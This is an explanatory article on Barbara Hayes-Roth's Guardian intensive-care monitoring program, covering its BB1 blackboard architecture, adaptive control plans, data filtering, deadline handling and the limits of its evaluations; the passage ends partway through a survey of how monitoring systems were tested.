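# Guardian: Barbara Hayes-Roth's Intensive Care Monitoring Agent and Her Research on Adaptive Intelligent Systems

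## What Guardian was built to do and where it came from

Guardian was an experimental computer program for monitoring patients in intensive care. Barbara Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, led its development from the late 1980s to the late 1990s, working with physicians and other computer scientists. The program read measurements from a patient and from the machines supporting that patient, looked for signs of trouble, diagnosed their causes and proposed treatment. Hayes-Roth also used it to study the more general question of how a program should behave when it has more to reason about than it has time or computing power for.

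Most patients in a surgical intensive care unit have at least one failing organ system, usually the lungs or the heart. A ventilator (a machine that helps the patient breathe) or another device does the organ's work until the organ heals, which usually takes several days. Life support is expensive and uncomfortable and has side effects, so the staff want to withdraw it as soon as possible, which is called weaning. Meanwhile, they must detect and treat any other problems. Hayes-Roth wrote in *Architecture for Adaptive Intelligent Systems* (1993) that sensors may record 100 variables several times a second, while laboratory results and X-ray readings arrive at irregular intervals. How much a reading matters depends on the patient's condition, and treating one problem can interfere with treating another.

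No one staff member watches all of this. *Distributing Intelligence Within an Individual* (Hayes-Roth, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) illustrates the danger with a hypothetical patient, a man who has had emergency surgery to replace his aorta, the major blood vessel in the abdomen. At 3 a.m., twelve hours after leaving the operating room, he is producing 15 cc of urine an hour. Anything under 60 is a significant problem, but the figure has held steady for three hours and the nurse is busy with a much less stable patient. The surgeon notices the low output on the chart at 6 a.m. By then the man has a significant chance of kidney failure, which has a mortality of 90 percent according to the paper.

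A simple alarm set at 60 cc would have caught this one. In the other scenario, which is harder to fix, the hospital has all the necessary information but it doesn't reach the radiologist who could use it. The radiologist has to read a chest film with only the words "Post-op chest" for context. Telling fluid in the lungs from acute respiratory distress syndrome requires the patient's filling pressures, which are somewhere in a chart that there is no time to search, so the radiologist gives a hedged reading.

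Other researchers had already tried to help with such problems. Uckun (1994), in *Intelligent systems in patient monitoring and therapy management*, traced this work back to VM, a program of the late 1970s for patients on ventilators. VM adapted the methods of MYCIN, an earlier medical expert system, to data that change over time. Lawrence Fagan, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on VM, later discussed the monitoring task with the Guardian group. Uckun's 1992 survey of the field gathered reports on 32 projects, 20 of them in cardiovascular monitoring or ventilator management. Most covered only a narrow range of problems. Uckun, who worked on Guardian himself, counted it among these narrow systems because its medical knowledge covered the care of patients after heart surgery.

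### From planning errands to BB1

Hayes-Roth's earlier research was on planning. In 1979 she and Frederick Hayes-Roth analyzed a record of one person planning a list of errands. In their model, as Murdock (1997) summarizes it, mental "specialists" work at different levels of abstraction and communicate through a shared blackboard. A detail, such as two shops being on the same street, may lead the planner to change the plan for the whole day, so planning does not move steadily from a broad outline down to the details. The Hayes-Roths called this opportunistic planning.

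The blackboard model came from speech recognition. In *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, Nii (1986) identifies Hearsay-II, which evolved between 1971 and 1976, as the first blackboard system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it under a five-year speech project of ARPA, the US defense research agency, and demonstrated it in September 1976 (Erman and Lesser, 1978, *Hearsay-II*). Frederick Hayes-Roth co-authored the standard 1980 paper on the system.

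The blackboard method suits speech recognition because no single kind of knowledge, such as sound or grammar, is enough to decode speech. A blackboard system divides its expertise among independent modules, called knowledge sources, which all read from and write to one shared memory. One module might propose a word based on some sounds. Another might use that word to propose a phrase, which might then support a doubtful word elsewhere. Modules do not call each other directly, so a programmer can add, improve or remove one without rewriting the rest.

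At any moment several modules may have something to contribute, and the computer has to choose which one to run next. This is the problem of control, and a bad choice wastes time on details that do not matter. In a 1985 paper, "A Blackboard Architecture for Control", Hayes-Roth proposed to treat control as the same kind of problem as the task itself. In her system, BB1, some modules reasoned about the task and others reasoned about what to work on, and the latter also wrote their decisions into the shared memory. A BB1 program could therefore build a strategy, follow it and change it as the situation changed.

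Hayes-Roth, Buchanan and colleagues (1986) gave BB1 an early trial in PROTEAN, a program for working out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in solution. The available measurements rule out many arrangements of a protein's parts but leave more than one possible, so the program had to find all the shapes that fit the evidence. The order of steps matters in such a search, and Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987) used PROTEAN to show that BB1 could combine three ways of choosing the next one: following a plan from the general to the particular, turning to whatever looked promising, and working back from a desired result to the steps that would make it possible.

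Monitoring intensive care patients was a much harder test for BB1 than modeling a protein, because a patient's condition may worsen while the program is still running.

### One individual instead of a team

The obvious design for a monitoring program would have copied a critical care team, with one module for each member and messages passing between them. On such a team, the surgeon knows the cause of the patient's problem and the overall plan of care, the nurse knows how the last hour went, the respiratory therapist knows the ventilator, and the radiologist can read the films. Researchers in distributed AI, the study of systems in which separate agents cooperate on a task, were building teams of that sort in the 1980s.

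Hayes-Roth and colleagues modeled Guardian on a single individual rather than on a hospital's division of labor. Hospitals divide the work, they argued, because medical knowledge has outgrown any one practitioner and because specialists are too valuable to spend their time on the routine 80 percent of monitoring. As a result, the person with the right knowledge is rarely at the bedside when it is needed. Neither reason for dividing the work applies to a program, which can hold all the relevant knowledge and stay with one patient around the clock.

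They favored central direction because they thought it made the demands of the task easier to meet. The program has to keep taking in data while it reasons, and keep reasoning while it acts. It needs a quick, rough method for when time is short, and it must fall back on first principles when a problem lies outside its clinical knowledge. It also has to reconcile its conclusions into one consistent picture of the patient and drop lines of reasoning that are no longer worth pursuing.

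Guardian's developers described it metaphorically as an "individual" but still presented it as a contribution to distributed AI. The program consisted of many separate modules, some of which ran on different machines and controlled their own work locally. The modules shared a common memory and a central reasoning system that set their priorities.

The authors took their evidence from real hospitals from William Knaus, an intensive care researcher who had studied more than 5,000 patients in thirteen medical centers. By their account, Knaus concluded that survival depended more on the exchange of information within the team than on other factors, such as how much specialized treatment patients received. This supports the claim that poor communication kills patients, but it does not show that a program organized as an individual would do better than one organized as a team, since software modules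 have no shift changes to interrupt their communication. It is also an equally good reason to improve communication among the staff. The authors did not build a team version for comparison. They called their conclusions preliminary and said that extending Guardian would provide the evidence on whether central coordination worked.

### People, money and versions

Reed Hastings and Nicholas Parlante worked on a version of Guardian that predates the October 1988 report by Hayes-Roth, Michael Hewett, Richard Washington, Rattikorn Hewett and Adam Seiver. Seiver was a physician at the Palo Alto Veterans Administration Medical Center, which paid for his part in the project. The program in the report dealt mainly with breathing problems. A simulation stood in for both the patient and the ventilator, and the program could act only through a graphical display for the staff. The same five people described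 the work to a wider AI audience in *Intelligent Monitoring and Control* (Hayes-Roth, Washington and colleagues, 1989).

Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, sponsored the research at Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory. Early funding came from DARPA (as ARPA was then called) and the National Institutes of Health, with gifts from Rockwell International and FMC. By 1990 the Electric Power Research Institute and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research were also contributing.

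*Intelligent Real-Time Problem Solving (IRTPS)*, edited by Erman (1990), helps explain why the Air Force was interested in hospital monitoring. It reports on a workshop that the Air Force sponsored near Santa Cruz in November 1989. The Air Force wanted software that could replan missions and assess threats while events were still unfolding, and its program managers judged that real-time AI lagged "far behind the needs" of such applications. They gave seed money to three research teams to define the problem, including a Stanford team made up of Hayes-Roth and Yoav Shoham. Intensive care posed many of the same difficulties, including hard time limits, uncertain data and conflicting goals.

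The group grew in the early 1990s. David Ash, Anne Collinot and Ángel Viña joined Washington, Rattikorn Hewett and Seiver as Hayes-Roth's co-authors on *Guardian* (1992), the journal article on the version that the group called demonstration 4. That version followed about twenty continuously measured variables and a few measured occasionally. In December 1993 Hayes-Roth reported that demonstration 5 was under development, with a much larger medical knowledge base and about 100 variables. By then NASA and ARPA were funding the work alongside the Air Force. Part of the ARPA money came through Teknowledge, a company that had begun a four-year effort to make intelligent controllers faster to build. Frederick Hayes-Roth, Erman and Terry of Teknowledge described that effort in *Distributed Intelligent Control and Management (DICAM) Applications and Support for Semi-Automated Development*.

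Most of Hayes-Roth's co-authors had changed by the time of *Guardian* (Hayes-Roth, Uckun and colleagues, 1994), a one-page conference entry written with Serdar Uckun, Jan Eric Larsson, the anesthesiologist David Gaba, Juliana Barr and Jane Chien. The medical focus had settled on patients recovering from heart surgery. An abstract from the same year, also titled *Guardian* (Hayes-Roth, 1994), still described the system as experimental. Larsson contributed a way of describing the body by its goals and the functions that serve them. *Goals and functions of the human body* (Larsson, Hayes-Roth and Gaba, 1997) explains how Guardian used such models to analyze alarms, diagnose faults and generate explanations.

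### Limited by knowledge and by architecture

Hayes-Roth set out the theory behind the project most fully in the 1993 report. She defined an intelligent agent as something that continuously perceives changing conditions in its environment, acts to affect them, and reasons to interpret what it perceives, solve problems and decide what to do. The definition covers animals and people as well as programs. Agents differ in the range of situations in which they can function, which she called their niche. A niche includes the tasks the agent must perform, the resources it has for them, the conditions it works under and the standards by which others judge it.

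By that measure, the AI programs of the day had very small niches. Hayes-Roth described a typical one as performing a single isolated task by a single correct method, and its designers wanted correct and complete answers. In intensive care, several tasks run at once, and the data or medical model that a method needs may be missing. If a patient develops several problems together, the agent succeeds if it handles the critical ones well enough and soon enough to save the patient's life, even if the treatment is not the best possible and the lesser problems go untreated. Hayes-Roth called an agent that could adjust to such conditions an "adaptive intelligent system".

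Hayes-Roth accepted the view, from a 1991 paper by Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, that existing programs were confined to narrow niches because they were "knowledge-bound", meaning that they contained too little knowledge. She added that they were also "architecture-bound". By architecture she meant the general design of an agent, including the parts that handle perception, reasoning and action and the connections among them. In a narrow niche almost any design will do, and more knowledge improves performance. As the niche grows more complex, she argued, extra knowledge helps less and less because the agent has no way to apply the right knowledge at the right time. For example, a program might contain everything a cardiologist knows and still be working through a minor abnormality when the patient's airway closes.

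She offered this as a hypothesis. Her main example was people. She wrote that they cope with many niches partly because of what they know but more fundamentally because of how the human nervous system is organized. But people differ from the programs of 1993 in both knowledge and organization, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. A direct test would give two programs with different architectures the same medical knowledge and have each manage the same difficult patient.

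Hayes-Roth required an architecture to support every kind of adjustment that the ward required. Among architectures that did, she preferred the one with the fewest separate mechanisms. Hers relied on one, an explicit plan for the agent's reasoning that the agent writes and revises as it works. She allowed that further study might find several architectures that met the requirement.

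## How Guardian was meant to reason under time pressure

Guardian consulted its control plan before every reasoning operation. The plan listed the kinds of operation to prefer at the moment and their priorities. BB1, the blackboard system underneath Guardian, repeated a three-step cycle, which Hayes-Roth and colleagues described in 1988. An agenda manager listed the operations that recent events had made possible, each one a small inference. A scheduler picked the operation that best matched the control plan. An executor then carried it out and recorded the result in the shared memory as a new event, which could make further operations possible.

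If a patient's urine output falls, one operation classifies the change as a drop in the flow of a fluid. This triggers another operation, Find-Generic-Causes, which looks up and records what can reduce a flow in general, such as a blockage or a leak upstream. Each recorded cause triggers more operations. Some look for the part of the urinary system that might be blocked, some look for causes further back, and some check patient data to choose between the candidates. Find-Generic-Causes works equally well for a drop in the air a patient inhales.

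Other operations write the control plan. Respond-to-Urgent-Problem runs when a critical reading arrives and adds an entry for responding quickly to the condition. The entry's priority is proportional to how critical the condition is, and the entry ends once Guardian achieves the goal specified in it. Entries use a restricted, English-like language, which the scheduler interprets with stored definitions. Monitoring, diagnosing and correcting a problem all count as responding to it, and an operation counts as quick if it is fast compared with the alternatives.

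### A drop in blood pressure

In the 1993 report that became a journal article in 1995, Hayes-Roth illustrated the mechanism with a simplified episode from a simulated patient. The control plan starts with two entries: update the plan whenever possible, at priority 5, and monitor patient data, at priority 3. Nothing yet calls for a new plan, so the first entry has no effect, and Guardian runs one monitoring operation after another on heart rate, blood pressure and other data.

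A monitoring operation finds abnormally low blood pressure. This makes three new operations possible. One would update the control plan, and the other two would begin a diagnosis by different methods. They compete with the monitoring operations that new readings keep triggering. Guardian chooses the update because it matches the plan's entry at priority 5. The update adds an entry at priority 3 to respond quickly to the low blood pressure, and lowers the priority of monitoring to 1.

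Both diagnostic operations match the new entry, but one uses a faster method and so fits "quickly" better. Guardian runs it, and further operations trace the problem to low fluid intake. Guardian increases the patient's fluids and then checks that the blood pressure has risen as expected. Once a reading is normal, the goal is met, and another update removes the emergency entry and returns monitoring to 3.

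Guardian shifted from routine monitoring to emergency treatment and back by adding one entry to its plan and changing the priority of another. Anyone can read the plan and see why the program acted as it did. But rewriting the plan takes up a cycle when time is shortest, and the result depends on someone having chosen sensible priority values, which Hayes-Roth did not derive from anything. If the update had left monitoring at 3, for example, monitoring and diagnosis would have tied.

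### Limiting what comes in

Sensors keep sending data even when the system lowers the priority of monitoring. In one simulated set-up, they sampled twenty variables up to ten times a second, producing up to 200 values a second, while the reasoning system could take in at most one a second. Each value it accepted could also set off a chain of operations, so even a modest excess of input could overload it.

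Washington and Hayes-Roth (1989), in *Input Data Management in Real-Time AI Systems*, showed that simple filters can fail to be both selective and responsive. A filter strict enough for a crisis discards useful data when the patient is stable, and one that passes only the variables relevant to the current problem will miss the next problem. Their alternative took account of the system's resources and current tasks.

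In the 1993 design, a separate perception system did the filtering while the reasoning system worked. The programmer fixed in advance which variables to sense and which of their values counted as critical. The reasoning system adjusted three other settings as it ran: the total rate of incoming data, the relevance of each variable, and the form of the data, such as raw numbers, running averages or hourly highs and lows. The perception system shared out the total rate in proportion to relevance. If R is the total rate and wᵢ the relevance of variable i, then that variable gets

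rᵢ = R × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Guardian monitors twenty equally relevant variables and its reasoning system receives one value a second in total, so each variable arrives once every 20 seconds. Blood pressure then falls. Guardian halves the total rate to free time for diagnosis, keeps blood pressure at relevance 3 and lowers the other nineteen variables from 3 to 1. Although the reasoning system now receives half as much data, it gets blood pressure more often than before, about every 15 seconds, and each of the other variables about every 44.

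The perception system passed on every critical value it sensed, even when the variable had little current relevance, so a dangerous heart rate would still get through during a blood pressure crisis. This rule cannot help with a variable that nobody is measuring at the time, such as a blood gas level between laboratory tests.

Values that passed the filter went into a buffer of limited size. Guardian took the highest-priority items first and, among items of equal priority, the newest. When the buffer overflowed, Guardian dropped the oldest of the lowest-priority items. The design also called for old items to expire, but the group had not yet implemented this in 1993.

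Guardian also used the buffer to judge whether the data rate was right. Overflow meant it was losing information, and an empty buffer meant it had time to spare. An early version changed the rate only after the buffer had overflowed or emptied. The next version followed the trend in the number of waiting items and adjusted the rate before either happened, which gave smoother control. Guardian could also use the control plan to predict its load, as in the blood pressure episode, where it cut the data rate as soon as it adopted the plan to respond.

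### When to plan and when to react

Control plans could also determine how far ahead the program committed to actions. Hayes-Roth distinguished four control modes by how uncertain the environment is and how many actions would achieve the goal. For example, there are many ways to warm a patient who is cold after surgery, but only one way to treat a severe pneumothorax, in which air leaks through a hole in the lung into the chest and squeezes the lungs. The treatment is to put a tube through the chest wall to let the air out.

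| | Few actions will work | Many actions will work |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable environment** | Planning: a fixed sequence of specific actions, as in presenting a patient to doctors on rounds | Dead reckoning: a sequence of broad kinds of action, as in warming a cold patient |
| **Uncertain environment** | Reaction: specific actions, each tied to a condition and in no fixed order, as in responding to high airway pressure | Reflex: broad classes of conditions and actions in no fixed order, as in managing a volatile patient |

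Guardian would change mode by writing a different kind of control plan. The plan's entries can name specific actions, which commits Guardian to them, or broad classes of action, which leaves the choice until later. Putting the entries in sequence lets it ignore everything except what the next step needs. Planning is therefore the fastest mode to carry out, but it takes preparation and cannot cope with unforeseen events. Reflex mode needs little preparation and can handle surprises, but it requires constant monitoring and produces behavior that is hard to predict. Mixtures are possible, and Hayes-Roth placed weaning a patient from the ventilator between planning and reaction.

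An agent would first have to recognize which situation it was in. Hayes-Roth suggested that it could store facts about risk, such as which operations tend to lead to complications, or watch for signs such as widely varying readings and treatments that don't have the expected effect. Much of this describes what Guardian should or might do. She wrote that the system then running performed "rudimentary versions" of each kind of adaptation.

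She treated the choice of reasoning method in the same way. For diagnosis, Guardian had associative reasoning, which used known links between symptoms, faults and standard treatments. It also had model-based reasoning, which was slower but could trace causes through a model of the body when a problem was unfamiliar. For prediction she compared four methods by what they need:

- Quantitative simulation needs equations and plenty of current data. It gives precise answers.
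- Causal modeling needs a model of what causes what but less data, and its answers are qualitative.
- Pattern extrapolation needs no model. It projects a trend, such as a rising temperature, from a large amount of data.
- Case-based reasoning, which also needs no model, assumes that this patient will fare as similar patients did.

For example, Guardian might have to predict the side effects of aspirin for a patient in pain after surgery. Suppose it has many past cases that might be relevant, no equations, and a simple causal model in which aspirin thins the blood and may lead to internal bleeding. The causal model is the best choice, and Guardian can make sure it uses that model by changing the control plan entry from predicting side effects to predicting them causally.

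Hayes-Roth's analysis assumes, for simplicity, that more knowledge and data always improve the answer and that the agent will use whatever resources it has to get the best one. The second assumption fits poorly with a theory about scarce time. She acknowledged that a fuller account would include the cost of resources and the value of the answer.

### Two problems at once

Guardian kept separate records of its observations, expectations and intentions, and mismatches between them triggered new tasks. In another of Hayes-Roth's scenarios, the peak inspiratory pressure, the highest pressure in the airway as the ventilator delivers a breath, is rising. Guardian reaches a partial diagnosis, that the patient cannot inhale enough air, and predicts that blood oxygen will fall. This conflicts with the intention to keep the patient in a normal state, so Guardian interrupts the diagnosis to raise the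 oxygen supply. It then resumes the diagnosis and identifies a pneumothorax. It predicts that the patient may die, so it has a chest tube inserted before finishing its plan to bring blood oxygen back to normal.

Because intermediate results stayed in the shared memory, Guardian could leave a task half done and return to it. When several problems competed, it had to decide which task to postpone. A series of individually reasonable decisions may use up all the available resources, so that no problem gets treated in time. Hayes-Roth called the decisions that divide resources among competing activities meta-control. In BB1, these decisions were additional entries in the control plan and influenced later entries.

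She showed the effect with two runs in which the same simulated patient develops low blood pressure from dehydration and then high airway pressure from a pneumothorax. In one run, the meta-control entry ranks urgent problems first, monitoring second and other problems third. When the airway pressure rises, Guardian suspends work on the blood pressure and keeps monitoring. In the other run, the entry calls for an immediate response to perceived problems. Guardian then works on both problems and cuts back on monitoring until it has dealt with the airway pressure.

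With the ranking, Guardian treats the pneumothorax sooner and the dehydration later, and it continues to monitor readings unrelated to either, such as heart rate. With the immediate-response rule, it treats the dehydration sooner, takes longer to treat the pneumothorax and is less likely to notice a third problem. Hayes-Roth wrote that either strategy could be better, depending on how one values the outcomes. She did not give those values or say how Guardian would choose between the two entries, so the runs show that the mechanism can carry out both strategies, but not that it can choose the right one.

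### Whether any of this guarantees a deadline

Nothing described so far ensures that Guardian finishes in time. Giving the most critical task the highest priority gets it done as early as possible, but that may still be too late, for example when a diagnosis takes four minutes and the patient needs it within three.

Musliner (1993), in *CIRCA*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, explained that a real-time system need not be fast but has to be predictably "fast enough" for its environment. He listed medical monitoring among the hard real-time domains, where a missed deadline may be catastrophic. Dodhiawala, Sridharan and colleagues worked at FMC, which had helped fund Guardian, and had built a blackboard system of their own. In *Real-Time AI Systems*, they held that a system needs responsiveness to new events, timeliness in meeting deadlines, and graceful adaptation to changes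 in workload, as well as speed. Guardian's filters and control plans serve responsiveness and adaptation well, but the system is weak on timeliness.

Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, criticized two kinds of system and cited Hayes-Roth's work, among others, under both. The first kind deliberates about what to do on every cycle, however little time there is. The second leaves deliberation to a separate module with no limit on its response time. In their own Procedural Reasoning System, new events could interrupt any decision procedure, and simple default rules kept down the number of options to consider. This limited the time needed to notice an event, but they conceded that responding within a set time also required careful design of the decision procedures.

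The criticism fits the original BB1 cycle, which considered every possible operation before choosing one. A crisis produces more events and so more operations to compare, which makes the cycle slowest when speed matters most. Around 1990 Hayes-Roth replaced it with a "satisficing" cycle, which settles for a good enough choice. As Decker, Garvey and colleagues (1992) explain in *Real-Time Control of Approximate Processing*, the new cycle takes a limited number of events, starting with the most important, and looks for a limited set of operations for each, starting with the most promising. A deadline can interrupt the search at any point, and the cycle then returns the best operation found so far.

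This limits the time it takes to choose a step, but a diagnosis needs many steps. Decker and colleagues argued that a blackboard system with hard deadlines must also estimate how long each present and future task will take, and be able to change tasks that are going to overrun. Their scheduler could postpone less important work or switch to a rougher method. They demonstrated it on a simulated tracking problem in which the program had to warn a fish of an attacking duck within six sensor cycles. The approach uses all the time available instead of keeping an answer ready, so there may be no answer if a deadline arrives earlier than predicted.

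Hayes-Roth's group took the opposite course with ReAct, a Guardian component unrelated to the later language-model method of the same name. Ash's Stanford thesis, *Diagnosis using action-based hierarchies for optimal real-time performance* (1993), starts from the fact that some treatments help with many faults, though less than the right treatment for a known fault would. An agent that runs out of time before completing a diagnosis can still use one of these treatments.

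A decision tree, the usual way to organize diagnostic tests, puts the most informative test first. Ash and Hayes-Roth explained in *A Comparison of Action-Based Hierarchies and Decision Trees for Real-Time Performance* (1993) that this suits an agent that needs a complete diagnosis and has no use for a partial one. They proposed instead an action-based hierarchy, which starts with the test that most improves the value of the best available action.

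A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A patient has one of four equally likely faults: a pneumothorax or one of three lesser faults, A, B and C. Extra oxygen is worth 40 points whatever the fault. A chest tube is worth 100 if there is a pneumothorax and −100 if there is not. The specific remedy for each lesser fault is worth 50 if it is the right one and nothing otherwise. Three tests are available:

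- Test 1 separates pneumothorax and A from B and C.
- Test 2 detects a pneumothorax.
- Test 3 detects B.

Test 1 divides the possibilities evenly and yields one bit of information, compared with about 0.8 for each of the other tests, so a decision tree begins with it. But whatever the result, two faults remain possible and extra oxygen is still the best action, worth 40. Test 2 detects the pneumothorax in one case out of four, and the best action is then a chest tube, worth 100. In the other three cases, the best action is still oxygen, worth 40. The best action after test 2 is therefore worth 55 on average, compared with 40 after test 1, so the action-based hierarchy begins with test 2.

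| Tests finished before the deadline | Average value, decision tree | Average value, action-based hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 55 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The hierarchy does better than the tree if there is time for only one test, but worse if there is time for exactly two. With time for all three, the order does not matter. The advantage of the action-based method therefore depends on how likely the agent is to run out of time early. Ash also analyzed how much work it takes to build such hierarchies and found that the amount was not prohibitive.

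ReAct comes closer than the satisficing cycle to a real guarantee, because an action is available from the start and testing can only refine it. But it guarantees only that there will be some action by the deadline. If the deadline comes before test 2, the patient with a pneumothorax gets only extra oxygen and may die.

CIRCA, the system in Musliner's thesis, offered a stronger kind of guarantee by dividing the work between two subsystems. One only ran a schedule of reactions that CIRCA had checked in advance against the deadlines. The other used AI methods, with no fixed time limit, to work out which reactions to prepare next. Slow reasoning could therefore delay an improvement to the schedule but not a reaction already on it. When the reactions would not all fit, CIRCA had to give something up. In Musliner's main example, a robot packed objects from a conveyor belt and also had to answer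 emergency alerts, and one option was to stop guaranteeing that no object would fall off the belt.

Hayes-Roth accepted that CIRCA could guarantee hard deadlines where they were feasible, but objected that it adapted only its schedule and did not adjust its perception or choice of reasoning method, as Guardian did. CIRCA's guarantee depends on an accurate model of what can happen and how soon, which is reasonable to expect for a conveyor belt but much harder to provide for a patient whose problem nobody has yet identified. But some emergencies on the ward have well-known remedies and little time to apply them, and for these a checked schedule would be safer than relying on priorities. Hayes-Roth's architecture left room for something similar in its direct links from perception to action, which bypassed the reasoning system and worked at least ten times faster. She also wrote that she would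 want to add other researchers' methods for bounded response times to her architecture.

She also compared her design with two better-known ones. Soar, developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, solves many kinds of problem by a general search and learns from experience to respond without searching. In her view, it lacked a mechanism for adapting perception or for deliberately choosing tasks, methods and control modes. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture stacks layers of simple behavior, each reacting continuously to the sensors and constraining the layer below. It had worked mainly for controlling the movement of mobile robots, and no one had extended it to reasoning. Hayes-Roth did not claim that these architectures were incapable of the adaptations she wanted, only that nobody had demonstrated them. She compared the published designs and did not run the systems on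 a common task.

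## What the demonstrations and simulator tests showed

Hayes-Roth valued sufficiency, the ability to support every adjustment the work demanded, over economy of mechanism. No part had to be the best of its kind, as long as the parts worked together. She thought the way to find out was to build and test programs. She quoted Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who had written that computer science would never have three laws of motion. She also preferred real problems to games and invented puzzles, because it is hard to design an artificial task that calls for every kind of adaptation.

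Builders can meet this standard too easily when they choose the test cases. If Guardian handles a scenario, its architecture is sufficient for that scenario, but a much simpler program might have handled it too. One could test whether the changing control plan made the difference by comparing Guardian with a version whose plan is fixed, using the same medical knowledge and simulated patients. If the fixed-plan version did just as well, the scenarios did not require adaptation.

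The design's economy is also hard to judge. Guardian used a single mechanism to adapt, but people still had to write the reasoning operations, set the priorities and define words such as "quickly" for the scheduler. A design with more mechanisms but less to write by hand could be simpler overall.

### Demonstrations

*Intelligent Monitoring and Control* (Hayes-Roth, Washington and colleagues, 1989) describes an early demonstration in which the patient had come out of surgery cold. A cold body uses less energy and so produces less carbon dioxide. The ventilator's standard settings of 8 breaths a minute and 1200 cc a breath, or 9.6 liters a minute, delivered more air than the patient needed, so the carbon dioxide in the blood fell too low. Guardian could respond within seconds by associative reasoning, while model-based reasoning took minutes.

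Guardian has two methods because of that gap in speed. If the slower one took only a moment longer, the choice between them would matter little. The choice was easy for this patient, because either method would probably have been in time. Doctors often see patients who are cold after surgery, so clinical experience covers the problem, and low carbon dioxide of this kind rarely kills within minutes. An unfamiliar problem with a short deadline would have been a harder test, because association might find no answer and the model might produce one too late.

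By the end of 1993 the group had applied demonstration 4, which followed about twenty continuous variables, to what Hayes-Roth called "a small number of simple, but realistic" scenarios. The program could detect faults, diagnose them, predict their course, plan treatment and explain its reasoning. This is some evidence that the architecture could combine many activities in one program, as intended, but a few simple scenarios provide much less evidence about how often it would go wrong.

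Demonstration 5, the planned version with about 100 variables and much more medical knowledge, was to perform the same tasks by more methods. Hayes-Roth expected it to be a better test of the architecture. Each piece of medical knowledge is another thing that a new reading might trigger, so a program with more knowledge has more actions to choose from at each step. Demonstration 4 had too little knowledge to make that choice very difficult, even for a program without good control. Hayes-Roth's claim that AI programs were "architecture-bound" implies that such a program would gain little from the extra knowledge, while Guardian would gain a lot.

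Hayes-Roth's laboratory also tried the architecture outside medicine. It built one agent to monitor power plant equipment and another to monitor the machines that make semiconductors, and demonstrated each on two or three simple scenarios. Both agents used models of how the equipment was built and worked to follow its operation, diagnose faults, predict what would happen next and explain their conclusions. A similar agent monitored the processing of materials.

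These agents are good evidence that the architecture was not tied to medicine, but weaker evidence that it could handle the hardest parts of intensive care. As Hayes-Roth noted, good models are easier to obtain for devices than for patients, because engineers design devices and have a record of how the parts fit together. A power plant agent can therefore use model-based reasoning where a medical one may have to rely on experience with earlier cases. Hayes-Roth claimed only "a modest success" in building experimental agents for several fields.

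### The filtering experiment

The project's best-known result comes from an experiment that Washington and Hayes-Roth reported in 1989, in which Guardian adjusted its own filtering and cut the incoming data to less than 10 percent of what the sensors produced. Hayes-Roth later wrote that this did not reduce the quality of its performance.

The size of the cut is less impressive than it looks. In one of the group's simulated set-ups, sensors read each variable up to ten times a second. Keeping every tenth reading, which takes no intelligence, would reduce that stream to 10 percent and still deliver every variable once a second, and most changes in a patient's condition take longer than that.

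The claim about quality is the important part of the result. A test of whether the adaptive filter was better than a simple one would give Guardian the same amount of data through each and compare how quickly it noticed and treated a new problem. Hayes-Roth's summary compares the filtered rate only with the original one. If the full stream of data overloads the reasoning system, as she argued, filtering should have improved Guardian's performance instead of merely preserving it. Perhaps the test cases left the program enough time even without the filter.

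### Guardian and physicians on the same cases

Near the end of the project, Larsson, Hayes-Roth, B. E. Smith and Gaba, the project's anesthesiologist, carried out the most ambitious test of Guardian, described in *Evaluation of a medical diagnosis system using simulator test scenarios* (1997). They ran Guardian on a series of realistic cases of patients recovering from heart surgery, gave the same cases to human test subjects, and compared Guardian's performance with that of physicians.

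Simulation has advantages for this purpose. The researchers know what is wrong with the patient because they chose the problem. They can give exactly the same case to a program and to several doctors, which no hospital can do with a living patient. They can also include rare but crucial events. A study on a ward might run for months without a case of some deadly complication, even though a monitoring program is most needed in such cases.

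A simulator may share the program's mistakes. If the same people wrote the rules for diagnosing a collapsed lung and the rules for simulating one, the program may recognize the simulated version perfectly and miss the real one. Larsson and colleagues used two simulators, one embedded in Guardian and one external, and the external one offers some protection if other people built it. A simulator may also produce cleaner data than a hospital, where electrodes come loose, patients turn over in bed and samples go missing. Uckun wrote in his survey of the field that many monitoring programs then in development did not deal adequately with such noise.

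The abstract of the 1997 paper gives no scores. It concludes that a system like Guardian "might indeed be useful in medical care", a much weaker claim than saying Guardian did as well as the physicians. The researchers called their method "informal but systematic" and presented it mainly as a way to test and verify a large medical knowledge base. For that purpose, a disagreement with a physician is useful whoever is right, because it points to a rule to check.

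Even if Guardian had clearly outperformed the physicians, the result would not have shown that its architecture was responsible. Guardian might have done better because Gaba and his colleagues had given it good medical knowledge, and a conventional program with the same knowledge might have outperformed the physicians too.

The same difficulty affects the group's other late experiments, which used the models that Larsson and colleagues described in *Goals and functions of the human body*. These multilevel flow models help when one fault sets off many alarms. If a patient's airway is blocked, for example, alarms for airflow, blood oxygen and heart rate may sound within a short time. A program whose model shows that the oxygen supply depends on airflow can treat the loss of airflow as the likely cause of the other alarms.

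Larsson and colleagues reported that these flow models took relatively little effort to build and were well suited to systems with hard deadlines. This was a useful addition, because Guardian's original design was weakest at meeting deadlines. They also reported experiments, but their abstract does not include the results. Any improvement from the flow models would come from a better way of writing down medical knowledge, so it would not show that an agent should plan its own reasoning.

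### Advice, action and the lack of trials

None of the 32 projects in Uckun's survey had gone through a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients receive the new treatment, and almost none of the systems were in clinical use. Uckun put this down largely to "our failure to demonstrate the potential benefits" in clinically significant studies. He wanted large trials to measure outcomes such as length of stay, cost, illness and death.

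He also explained why a monitoring program is harder to evaluate than one that gives a single diagnosis. It runs continuously, and some of its cycles may bring no new information, so a score for each cycle could be misleading. Researchers had found several ways around this:

- For VentPlan, an adviser on ventilator settings, they compared its suggested changes in oxygen with what physicians had decided in recorded cases.
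- For YAQ, which Uckun had helped to develop, an expert reviewed the program's diagnoses case by case.
- For CORE, a set of computerized ventilator protocols at LDS Hospital in Utah, they counted how often physicians followed its advice.

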